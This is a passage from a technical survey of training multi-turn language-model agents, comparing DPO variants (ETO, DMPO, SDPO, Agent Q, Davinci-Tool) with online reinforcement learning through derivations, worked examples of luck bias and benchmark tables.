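Their derivation also shows what each token's log-ratio means. At the optimum, $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $r + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is the TD error from the section on PPO, computed with soft values. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues illustrated this by taking a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changing the salary and the level of the job. A DPO-trained model's implicit rewards singled out the altered details and barely changed for the other tokens. They showed this in only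 a few examples and did not measure it systematically. In any single pair, DPO still weights every action equally, which *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) describes as a limitation of its own trajectory-level DPO.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues suggest that DPO on full trajectories could also teach an agent how to explore the web before it answers. Their derivation supports this only if the agent's history determines what each page will contain.

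A Python interpreter is nearly deterministic, because the same code normally gives the same output. Xiong and colleagues rely on this and state that their masked loss is valid only for deterministic replies. But a person may answer the same question in different ways, a search engine's results change, and a program may time out on a busy machine. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) likewise finds that assuming determinism is adequate for text-only reasoning but not for agents that interact with users and tools.

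Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, give a different reason why DPO fails over several turns. They argue that the partition function depends on the state, so it can't cancel when two trajectories pass through different states. But if replies are deterministic, the partition functions cancel within each trajectory, even though they don't cancel between the two. The paper's formula for the optimal policy has the immediate reward in the exponent, where a multi-turn problem needs $Q$. $Q$ includes the next state's value, which is $\beta$ times the log of that state's partition function, so each of these terms appears twice with opposite signs.

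For example, let $\beta = 1$ and suppose that running some code always leads to a state with a value of 0.7, from which the final answer earns 2. The first action's log-ratio is $0.7 - V(s_0)$ and the final answer's is $2 - 0.7$. The 0.7 cancels when they are added, leaving $2 - V(s_0)$. If the environment's replies were random, the first log-ratio would contain the average value of the possible next states, and the second would contain the value of the state that actually came up. The objection is therefore right about random environments, but only the difference between those two values, which is due to luck, remains in the sum, not the whole partition function. Shi, Yuan and colleagues concede that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in dynamic environments in general, and they present their own loss as a good approximation.

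### A risky action

Suppose an agent can choose a safe action that earns 0 or a risky one that earns +2 with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4. After the environment replies, the agent writes a fixed closing line, so the first action is its only choice. The risky action earns 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 on average. With $\beta = 1$, its log-ratio should therefore be 0.4 below the safe action's.

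Suppose people compare a safe trajectory with a risky one, judging by the outcomes, and their preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. They prefer the risky trajectory with probability σ(2), or 0.88, if it succeeded, and with probability σ(−4), or 0.02, if it failed. Overall they prefer it 53.6% of the time. With masking, the risky action has the same implicit reward whether it succeeded or failed, so DPO can only match the overall rate. It fits an implicit reward gap of log(0.536/0.464), or +0.14, in favour of the risky action. More data would only make this estimate more precise.

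The luck in this example is +2.4 after a success and −3.6 after a failure, which averages zero. It doesn't average out of the labels, because each reward passes through σ first and σ is nearly flat for large differences. A label therefore shows that the risky action lost, but hardly reflects the size of the loss. If the reward for failure were −40 instead of −4, the average reward would fall to −14.8, yet people would still prefer the risky trajectory 52.8% of the time and DPO would still favour it. The bias can also go the other way. An action that earns −2 with a probability of 0.6 and +4 with a probability of 0.4 has an average reward of +0.4, but DPO would fit −0.14.

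Automatic labels can make the error larger. If the better outcome always wins, as when unit tests determine the labels, the risky trajectory wins 60% of the comparisons and the fitted gap is +0.41. A smaller $\beta$ also moves DPO's policy further from the optimal one. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the original labels, the optimal policy would divide the ratio of the risky action's probability to the safe one's by 55, while DPO would multiply it by about 4. The error is small when the randomness is mild. With rewards a tenth as large, DPO fits −0.038 where the right value is −0.04.

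If the reference policy gives each action a probability of 0.5, the results with $\beta = 1$ are:

| Policy | Probability of the risky action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Optimal policy | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| DPO with masking | 0.54 | −0.21 |
| DPO without masking | 0.82 | −0.33 |

The last row applies the single-answer formula to the whole text, as if the model could choose the environment's reply. This calculation assumes the reference policy predicts the replies accurately. The "optimal" model then takes the risky action 82% of the time and predicts that the action will succeed 99.8% of the time, although the real rate is still 60%. Masking removes this overestimate but still leaves the agent slightly worse than before training.

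### Averaging over the luck

A policy gradient uses the reward itself, which doesn't pass through σ. Starting from equal probabilities, REINFORCE's estimate for the risky action's logit has three possible values:

| Sample | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.5 | 0 |
| Risky action, success | 0.3 | +1 |
| Risky action, failure | 0.2 | −2 |

The mean is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so training makes the risky action less likely. With the KL penalty included, the average update is zero only at the optimal probability of 0.40. But individual updates are noisy. A single success pushes the policy the wrong way, and without a baseline, it would take more than 400 samples to reduce the standard error to half the size of the gradient.

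The comparisons contain enough information to get this right. A reward model takes the whole trajectory as input, including the environment's reply, so it can learn that success is worth 2 more than the safe action and failure 4 less. Reinforcement learning can then average those scores over fresh episodes. DPO goes wrong when it replaces the reward with the policy's log-ratios, which can't distinguish a lucky episode from an unlucky one with the same actions. For the same reason, the equivalence between DPO and RLHF doesn't hold in such environments. The proof by Swamy and colleagues assumes that transitions are deterministic and known, and that each action only appends a token.

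Luck misleads other offline methods too. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, study algorithms that learn which actions preceded a given return and imitate them to get it again. In their gambling example, one action always earns 1, while another earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the data contain both equally often, a third of the episodes that earned 1 came from gambling. An agent that imitates those episodes gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. Dropping the failures leaves a dataset in which gambling always earns 1, which no policy could achieve in the real environment. The same problem affects fine-tuning a language model on successful trajectories only.

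Offline training doesn't cause this particular error. In experiments by Paster and colleagues, an offline algorithm that learns action values solved the gambling task perfectly, because it could average over the stored outcomes. Their own method also solved the task. It groups trajectories so that the groups carry no information about the environment's randomness, then labels each trajectory with its group's average return.

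### Labels and losses that allow for luck

DPO would get the risky action right if labellers judged decisions instead of outcomes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) contrasts the usual assumption that people compare total rewards with a model based on regret. Regret measures how far a trajectory's actions fall short of the best ones available, so buying a lottery ticket is equally bad whether the ticket wins or loses. To compute regret, Knox and colleagues remove a luck term at each transition, much like the one in the identity above.

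Labellers who compared the two actions by their soft values would prefer the risky one 40% of the time (σ(−0.4) ≈ 0.40), and DPO would fit the correct gap of −0.4. The two models of preference agree when transitions are deterministic and both trajectories share a starting state and run to the end, as is the case for ordinary text.

Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted real people's choices better than total reward did, but they collected those choices in a deterministic task. They suspect people can judge by either regret or total reward, depending on their training and how the question is asked. Judging decisions also requires enough expertise to recognise a good one, and a unit test checks only the result.

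Another option is to correct the loss. Xiong and colleagues propose training a value model, using it to estimate each trajectory's luck $L$, and adding the difference as a margin:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(\tau_w) - \hat r_\theta(\tau_l) + L_w - L_l\big)$$

In the example, the gap is −0.4. Adding luck of +2.4 gives 2 for a successful risky trajectory, and adding luck of −3.6 gives −4 for a failed one. These match the true reward differences, so the corrected loss is lowest at the right policy. But the correction needs a good value model, and DPO was appealing partly because it didn't need one. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this blurs the line between direct preference learning and classical reinforcement learning, and they leave the method for future work.

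*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) applies a related method to conversations. It defines a $Q$-function based on preferences between whole conversations and uses it to improve the policy at each state while keeping the policy close to the reference.

### Replies that nobody recorded

A stored trajectory contains the environment's responses only to the actions taken in it. If the recorded agent searched the web for an error message, but the policy in training would open the log file instead, the log file's contents aren't in the dataset. This problem remains even if the environment is deterministic, because we still don't know what a program would print if its output wasn't recorded.

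A reward model can score any single answer the policy writes. In a task with environment feedback, a new action leaves the trajectory unfinished until the environment responds, so even a perfect reward model can't score it yet. DPO may still make the new action more likely without any evidence about its consequences.

A learned model of the environment could fill in the missing replies. The theoretical algorithm of Xiong and colleagues fits both a reward function and the transition probabilities to all the data so far, then computes the best policy for that fitted model. A second policy explores where the rewards or the transitions are most uncertain. For a broad class of problems, the average shortfall per round from the optimal policy tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

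This guarantee covers random environments, but it depends on collecting new trajectories in every round. With a fixed dataset, the transitions would stay uncertain in states the stored actions never reached. The practical version of the algorithm, which uses the masked DPO loss, doesn't fit a transition model.

### Mistakes that compound

Gaps in the data do more damage as episodes get longer, because one unusual action changes every state after it. Shi, Yuan and colleagues describe how this happens in agents that imitate expert trajectories. The expert data can't cover every state, so a small error may put the agent in a state the data doesn't cover. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which takes it further from the data.

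Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of turns while it is in familiar states, and never recovers after its first mistake. On average, it spends about 2 turns off course in a 20-turn episode and about 37 in a 100-turn episode, which is nearly 19 times as many in an episode five times as long. If it could recover by the next turn, the averages would be only 0.2 and 1.

Preference pairs help somewhat, since the rejected trajectories contain mistakes and DPO makes those mistakes less likely. But a failed trajectory usually doesn't show how to recover. Its mistakes may also come from another model or an earlier version of the policy that went wrong in different places.

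The same problem arises in conversations. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) considers methods that train a model to write the next reply in a stored conversation. The base policy wrote the model's earlier turns in that conversation, but in use the trained policy writes them, so the histories differ from those in its training data. The paper calls this mismatch covariate shift and removes it by repeatedly generating new conversations with the current policy.

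The standard argument for training by interaction is that the model learns to recover from its own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this explains the advantage of online training for ordinary text, because a language model can't take back a token unless someone gives it a way to backtrack. Agents often can recover, for example by undoing an edit or rerunning a failed command. To learn when to do so, an agent needs training data from the states its own mistakes lead to.

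## Training agents on stored trajectories, and what online rollouts add

Developers can train an agent on stored trajectories without running its environment. The hardest part is credit assignment across turns, because often the only label is how the whole episode ended. Comparing shorter stretches of behaviour makes credit assignment more precise, but collecting the data requires more control over the environment.

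### Whole trajectories

*Trial and Error* (2024) introduces exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), which applies DPO to whole trajectories. An agent first learns to imitate expert trajectories, then attempts the training tasks itself. ETO pairs each failed attempt with a successful trajectory for the same task, and DPO trains the agent to prefer the successful one. Each round of DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, but between rounds the agent returns to the environment and produces new failures to train on.

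ETO only needs an environment that can start a task from the beginning and score the result. Its credit assignment is crude. Any opening turns that the two trajectories share cancel in the loss, but DPO pushes down every later action in the failed one. If the agent's only mistake comes on turn 3 of 10, the update also discourages turns 4 to 10, even if they were sensible attempts to recover.

*Trial and Error* lists this as a limitation, since ETO in effect assumes that the agent went wrong from the start. It suggests finding the first bad action, perhaps with GPT-4, and collecting an expert's continuation from that point. This requires an environment that can return to that point.

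### DMPO: less weight on later turns

Shi, Yuan and colleagues also compare whole trajectories, but they change how much each turn counts. Their method, direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO), starts from a different objective. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies would choose in a given state. DMPO's penalty compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action, which is called the occupancy measure:

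$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, \Pr_{\pi}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)}{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes early visits count more, and the denominator makes the values add up to one. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^{\pi}}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(d^{\pi} \,\|\, d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big)$$

Penalizing occupancy instead of actions is meant to reduce compounding errors. An occupancy penalty penalizes time spent in states that the reference policy rarely visits, so an agent in an unfamiliar state has a reason to return to familiar ones. A penalty on actions gives it no particular reason to do so.

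This objective has the same form as the one for single answers, with state–action pairs in place of answers. If $d$ could be any distribution, the best one would be

$$d^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\, \exp\big(r(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z$ is a sum over all states and actions, so it is a constant. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log (d^*/d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}) + \beta \log Z$. The sum of discounted rewards over a trajectory with $T$ turns therefore includes the term $\beta \log Z \cdot (1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. This term depends on $T$, so it doesn't cancel between trajectories of different lengths. DMPO therefore multiplies each trajectory's total reward by $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma^T)$ before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. The term becomes $\beta \log Z$ for both trajectories and cancels.

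The occupancy ratios are easy to compute. A state contains the whole history, so there is only one way to reach it, and the environment's probabilities cancel as before:

$$\log \frac{d^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_t,a_t)} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

The first action's log-ratio appears in the sum for every turn, while the last action's appears only once. Collecting the terms gives each trajectory a weighted implicit reward. If $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio of the action on turn $t$, this reward is

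$$\hat r_{\phi}(\tau) = \beta \sum_{t} \phi(t,T)\, \ell_t$$

The final loss compares the rewards of the preferred and rejected trajectories, as DPO does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_{\phi}(\tau_w) - \hat r_{\phi}(\tau_l)\big)\Big]$$

The weight on each turn is

$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

With every weight set to 1, this would be trajectory-level DPO. For a trajectory of five turns, the weights are:

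| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DMPO, γ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| DMPO, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

As $\gamma$ approaches 0, only the first turn counts. As it approaches 1, the weights fall by the same amount each turn, so no value of $\gamma$ gives ordinary DPO. The last turn, which may contain the final answer, always counts least. The weights depend only on a turn's position, so they don't distinguish a good action from a bad one on the same turn.

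The weak point of the derivation is the formula for $d^*$. An agent can't choose its occupancy freely, because the states it reaches depend on the environment's replies. In the previous section's example, a risky action succeeded 60% of the time. With the reward on the closing line, $d^*$ requires that action to succeed 99.8% of the time, which no policy can achieve. This constraint is why Shi, Yuan and colleagues concede that no loss is rigorous in dynamic environments. Taken literally, that is too broad, since a policy gradient from fresh rollouts does follow the true objective on average. The claim is more plausible for losses computed from stored pairs alone.

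The protection against compounding errors is also weaker than one would expect from the objective, because the final loss contains only stored states and provides no training signal for unfamiliar ones. The length normalisation solves a problem that the occupancy objective created. With the ordinary KL penalty, the identity in the previous section has no constant that grows with the number of turns.

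The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models in three simulated environments: WebShop (online shopping), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and ALFWorld (household tasks). The preferred trajectories came from experts, and the rejected ones were the fine-tuned agent's own attempts. Many of those attempts contained repeated actions or meaningless words. When the researchers kept these attempts in the data, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, but its average lead was only 0.6 points out of 100. DPO's scores fell quickly as the rejected trajectories got longer. DMPO's did not, presumably because it gives little weight to repetition and meaningless words near the end.

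They then removed the noisy attempts and trained Llama 2 7B again. These are average rewards, multiplied by 100:

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.1 | 56.8 | 56.0 |
| Imitating its own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 |
| ETO | 69.8 | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| DMPO | 70.1 | 72.4 | 61.7 |

The choice of rejected trajectories affected scores more than the choice of loss did. Cleaning the data raised DMPO's scores by 3.5, 10.5 and 3.3 points, while switching the same model from DPO to DMPO on the noisy data raised scores by 2.5, 1.8 and 0.8 points.

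PPO did badly here, and on new ScienceWorld tasks it scored below the supervised model. These scores come from *Trial and Error*, which used PPO as a baseline for ETO, so PPO may not have been tuned as carefully as ETO.

### Segments

*SDPO* (2025) trains agents for social conversation by comparing segments of a few turns. It selects a key segment from a good conversation and one of the same length from a bad conversation, then applies the loss only to those turns. It did significantly better than ETO and DMPO on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated social interactions and the only benchmark in the experiments.

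Requiring equal lengths eliminates the partition function. This works under DMPO's objective because, without discounting, every turn adds the same constant. The requirement is also restrictive, since a mistake and its correction may take different numbers of turns, and *SDPO* lists it as a limitation.

The ordinary objective leads to a different condition. Summing the previous section's reward formula over $k$ turns, starting at turn $t$, gives

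$$\beta \sum_{i=t}^{t+k-1} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)} = \sum_{i=t}^{t+k-1} r(s_i,a_i) + V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t) - L$$

where $L$ is the luck within the segment. If two segments start from the same state, $V(s_t)$ cancels whatever their lengths. If they start from different states, equal lengths don't make it cancel.

The formula also shows that a segment's label must include $V(s_{t+k})$, the expected return from the segment's final state, as well as any reward earned within the segment. For example, a concession in a negotiation may look bad by itself and still lead to the best deal.

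### Single actions from the same state

For a single action, the formula reduces to $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The luck term disappears because $Q$ already averages over the environment's replies. Two actions from the same state also share $V(s)$, so it cancels when they are compared. DPO on such pairs therefore reaches the optimal policy if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with $Q$ in place of the reward. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) states this as a theorem, adapted from earlier work on mathematical reasoning.

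The difficulty is now estimating $Q$, which requires trying both actions from the same state and observing what follows. These trials also supply replies that an ordinary stored trajectory lacks.

Agent Q builds preference pairs using Monte Carlo tree search on websites. At each page, the model proposes several actions, and the same base model, prompted as a critic, ranks them by how useful they look. The search favours actions that have worked well or that it has rarely tried. It carries one out, lets the policy finish the task and records a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. It then updates the success rate of every action along the path. An action's value is the average of this rate and a score based on the critic's ranking. Any two actions on the same page become a preference pair if their values differ by more than a threshold.

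The main test was booking tables on OpenTable, a live restaurant website, with GPT-4V judging whether each booking succeeded. The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| Imitating 600 successful trajectories | 67.2% |
| Then DPO on whole trajectories | 71.8% |
| Then DPO on single actions, success rates only | 75.2% |
| Then DPO on single actions, with the critic | 81.7% |

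The last three rows start from the imitation model. Training on single actions instead of whole trajectories added 3.4 points, and using the critic's rankings added another 6.5. On WebShop, the full method gained only 0.9 points over trajectory-level DPO. Putta and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to shorter tasks, since a WebShop task takes about 7 steps and an OpenTable booking about 14. In short episodes, the final result is enough to work out which actions helped.

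Tree search requires the agent to go back and try something else, which it can do after opening a search page but not after sending an email or making a payment. Putta and colleagues warn that their agent may make many mistakes while searching, some of them hard to reverse, which limits where developers can safely use it.

A simulated environment avoids this problem. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, built 191 simulated software domains whose exact state a program can save and restore. Each task has executable checks on its result. They first fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 30,395 verified trajectories. To make preference pairs, they ran the model through a task once, then restored the state at selected decision points and sampled alternative actions. The fine-tuned model then finished each branch, always choosing its most likely next token. If one action led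 to success and another to failure, they paired the two and applied the DPO loss only to that turn.

This method requires many runs for each pair. With three decision points and three alternatives at each, one task requires ten runs, and many of them may end the same way and yield no pair. But training on only 1,150 pairs raised scores from 85.1 to 88.2 on τ²-bench (customer service), from 60.6 to 62.8 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks (function calls) and from 52.8 to 56.2 on MCP-Atlas (mixed tools). The last gain amounts to three of 89 tasks. Most of the total improvement came from the earlier supervised fine-tuning, before which the scores were 52.4, 30.4 and 16.9. The main experiments don't include DPO on whole trajectories, so they don't show how much the finer credit assignment contributed.

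| Method | Unit of comparison | Turns that get credit or blame | What data collection needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Whole trajectory | All, equally | Restarting tasks and scoring the result |
| DMPO | Whole trajectory | All, early ones most | As ETO |
| SDPO | Segments of equal length | Those in the segment | A way to identify the key segment |
| Agent Q | Actions on the same page | One | Returning to earlier pages, many attempts |
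| Davinci-Tool | Actions from a restored state | One | Exact save and restore, executable checks |

Labels for single actions implicitly depend on the policy that finishes the task. In Davinci-Tool, that policy is the fine-tuned model. An action might allow a better solution that this model can't yet carry out, and the label would then count the action as a failure. The label could become wrong as training improves the model.

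### Fresh conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* tested a similar kind of label. A small language model played a teacher, and another played a student with particular learning habits. In one baseline, the researchers took two replies by the teacher, continued the conversation to the end from each, and labelled the replies by which conversation turned out better. In another, a judge directly compared the two replies by their expected effect on the conversation. RLHF with a reward for the whole conversation beat RLHF with either kind of label in about 60% of comparisons. The researchers suggest that direct judgements are inaccurate because a reply's later effects are hard to foresee, and that continuation-based estimates become biased as the policy changes.

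Judging replies one at a time can mislead even a careful rater. Suppose a chatbot can either answer a vague question immediately or ask for more detail. The better choice depends on how the user responds and what the chatbot does with the response.

The paper's own method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), compares whole conversations but still assigns credit to individual turns. The current policy holds two conversations from the same starting prompt, and a preference model predicts which one people would prefer. A value model learns to predict this result from each point in the conversation, and generalised advantage estimation turns its predictions into an advantage for each turn. In its exact form, the update is

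$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\; \pi_k(a \mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\; \exp\big(\eta\, Q_k(s,a)\big)$$

where $Q_k$ is the chance that the conversation beats one by the same policy, minus future KL penalties, $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. This version provably converges to a policy that no other policy beats on the penalised objective, called a Nash equilibrium. The version for language models approximates the update with a policy gradient.

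When Gemini Ultra judged 3-billion-parameter teacher models, a variant of MTPO beat multi-turn RLHF 86% of the time. MTPO also did well at selling cars for the highest price, a task with a true reward. With exact feedback, MTPO scored 57.1, compared with 58.4 for ordinary reinforcement learning directly on the prices. With feedback from learned models, MTPO scored 58.6 and RLHF scored 53.2.

MTPO averages over the user's random replies, but it averages the probability of winning rather than the reward. In the earlier gamble, the risky trajectory wins 53.6% of comparisons although its average reward is lower. MTPO would therefore favour the risky action, which is correct for its own objective but wrong if the goal is to maximise total reward.

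REFUEL, the method in *Regressing the Relative Future*, uses regression instead. From the same point $s$ in a conversation, the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ samples two replies, $a$ and $a'$, and continues each conversation to the end. A reward model gives the results scores of $R$ and $R'$. The loss is

$$\bigg(\frac{1}{\eta}\bigg[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a' \mid s)}\bigg] - \big(R - R'\big)\bigg)^2$$

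A squared loss is lowest at the average of its targets. In the gamble, the reward difference between the risky and the safe action is +2 with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4, so REFUEL fits the correct average of −0.4, whereas DPO fitted +0.14. REFUEL also doesn't need a separate value model, but it does need to sample new continuations from the middle of a conversation, which is easy with a simulated user and impractical with a real one.

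### A research agent trained offline

Web research agents are a demanding test for offline training. They answer hard questions by searching over many turns, and every search costs money. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an online training run of an 8-billion-parameter agent, using GRPO with eight attempts at each of 128 tasks per step. Fifty steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs.

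The search fees come to about 0.7 cents per attempt. The run also used 1,070 to 1,600 GPU-hours, which would cost more than the searches at any price above 33 cents an hour. For full training runs, Zhou and colleagues estimate search fees of over $2,900 for WebExplorer and over $4,300 for DeepDive, two earlier research agents.

Their own agent, OffSeeker, also has 8 billion parameters but never accesses the web during training. It was first fine-tuned on 33,000 trajectories generated by proprietary models. The fine-tuned agent then made several attempts at each of a set of tasks, and a language model scored them. Pairing the two best attempts at each task with the two worst gave about 21,000 preference pairs for DPO.

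These scores are percentages of questions answered correctly. GAIA tests general assistants, and the two BrowseComp benchmarks consist of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

| Agent | Training | GAIA | BrowseComp-zh (Chinese) | BrowseComp (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker, 8B | Supervised | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 |
| | Then DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 |
| WebExplorer, 8B | Online RL | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 |
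| DeepDive, 9B | Supervised | – | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| | Then online RL | – | 15.1 | 6.3 |
| WebSailor-v2, 30B | Supervised | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| | Then online RL | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 |

DPO improved OffSeeker on all six benchmarks in the study, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong research agents don't need online reinforcement learning. OffSeeker outscores some larger agents trained that way, such as WebSailor-32B, which scored 25.5 on BrowseComp-zh. But OffSeeker already had most of its ability after supervised training, so these results are stronger evidence for the value of its stored demonstrations than for DPO as a substitute for online training.

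The effects of online training varied widely. It raised WebSailor-v2's score on BrowseComp-zh by 15.8 points and lowered DeepDive's by 0.6. The agents differ in size, data and starting ability, so we can't tell from the table why the effects varied. WebExplorer is the closest match to OffSeeker in size, and each beat the other on three of the six benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues used their own GRPO run to study costs and did not compare its result with DPO's from the same starting model, which would have been the most informative test.

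Zhou and colleagues put OffSeeker's search costs during training at zero, but the stored trajectories also came from rollouts, which were run once beforehand. With at most four pairs per task, 21,000 pairs require at least 5,250 tasks and roughly 21,000 attempts. The supervised stage adds at least 33,000 more attempts. A typical task took about 11 tool calls, so the total is around 600,000 calls, or $600 if they were all searches. By this rough estimate, collecting the data may have cost more in fees than the 50 steps of GRPO. The saving comes from reusing the data, which Zhou and colleagues released, so anyone can now train on it repeatedly without paying for the searches again.

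### DPO and online RL on the same tasks

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* makes a more direct comparison. It trains the planner in a system that also has tools, a memory and a component that checks whether the evidence is sufficient. All the rows below use a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Flow-GRPO is a version of GRPO that assigns the final reward to every turn. Bamboogle and 2Wiki require searching for several linked facts, and AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition.

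| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 60.0 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 61.6 | 61.5 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 69.6 | 77.2 | 33.1 | 40.0 |
| DPO on trajectories and matched steps | 76.0 | 76.0 | 36.2 | 43.3 |
| The same, with more weight on hard pairs | 81.6 | 81.5 | 41.7 | 50.0 |

Flow-GRPO beat trajectory-level DPO by 8 to 16 points. Stale data can't be the reason, because the DPO pairs also came from fresh rollouts, the best and worst of four attempts by the current policy. Nor is GRPO's credit assignment any finer. If a share $p$ of a group's attempts succeed, the group's update, ignoring clipping, is

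$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\Big(\text{average score function of successes} - \text{average score function of failures}\Big)$$

This is the same contrast between good and bad trajectories that DPO uses, but weighted differently. DPO may have scored lower because it discarded the two middle attempts. The ranking may also have contributed, because its small penalties for tool calls and length could rank one failed attempt above another merely for being shorter. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

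Adding comparisons between similar steps in the two trajectories made credit finer and raised all four scores by 13 to 15 points. DPO then overtook Flow-GRPO on every benchmark except 2Wiki. A program matched the steps by action, tool and overlap in the agent's memory. Matched steps come from similar but not identical states, so the state values cancel only approximately, but this was evidently good enough to help. Matching steps this way also avoids having to restore the environment to an earlier state. The AIME scores are based on only 30 problems, so DPO's 3.3-point lead there is a single problem.

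*POLO* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent over several turns to improve a chemical property of a molecule. The agent modifies the molecule up to five times and sees a score after each attempt. On one property, single-turn reinforcement learning levelled off at a success rate of 67%, while the multi-turn agent reached 99%. Over five properties, the multi-turn agent averaged 84% with 500 evaluations. It learned to use earlier scores to choose its next change, which a single-turn agent cannot do. The full method also includes a preference loss and an evolutionary search after training, so the multiple turns don't account for all of the 84%.

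### Sparse rewards, slow environments and collapse

Online training needs some successes, and these become rare as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 20 turns and the agent must get every one right. If it gets each turn right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time, and about a third of groups of eight attempts contain no success. At 80% per turn, it completes the task 1% of the time, so most groups contain no success and GRPO can't learn from them. ETO and DMPO can still train on such tasks because an expert supplies the preferred trajectory.

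Wang and colleagues get more training signal from each rollout by ranking the molecules within it. Five turns give up to ten pairs, and they add a DPO-like loss on these pairs to the PPO objective without more evaluations. This is possible because every intermediate molecule has a score, whereas a half-finished web search has none unless a critic such as Agent Q's supplies one.

Slow environments also distort the reward. In the GRPO run by Zhou and colleagues, any attempt that took longer than ten minutes counted as a failure, so a good trajectory could fail by chance because the search service was slow. Each step also launched 1,024 attempts, and such bursts of requests can exceed a service's rate limits or make it fail. Asynchronous training keeps the hardware busy while slow attempts finish, but it doesn't reduce the cost of the searches.

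Training can also collapse after a long period of improvement, as it did in Hou and colleagues' GRPO run and with most of the asynchronous methods tested in *COPC*. Training on stored pairs avoids mismatches between sampling and training software, but a model trained with DPO can also get worse with further training.

Most developers of research agents have trained them both offline and online. Of the eight earlier systems that Zhou and colleagues list, six were trained first on stored trajectories and then online, one only offline, and one only online.
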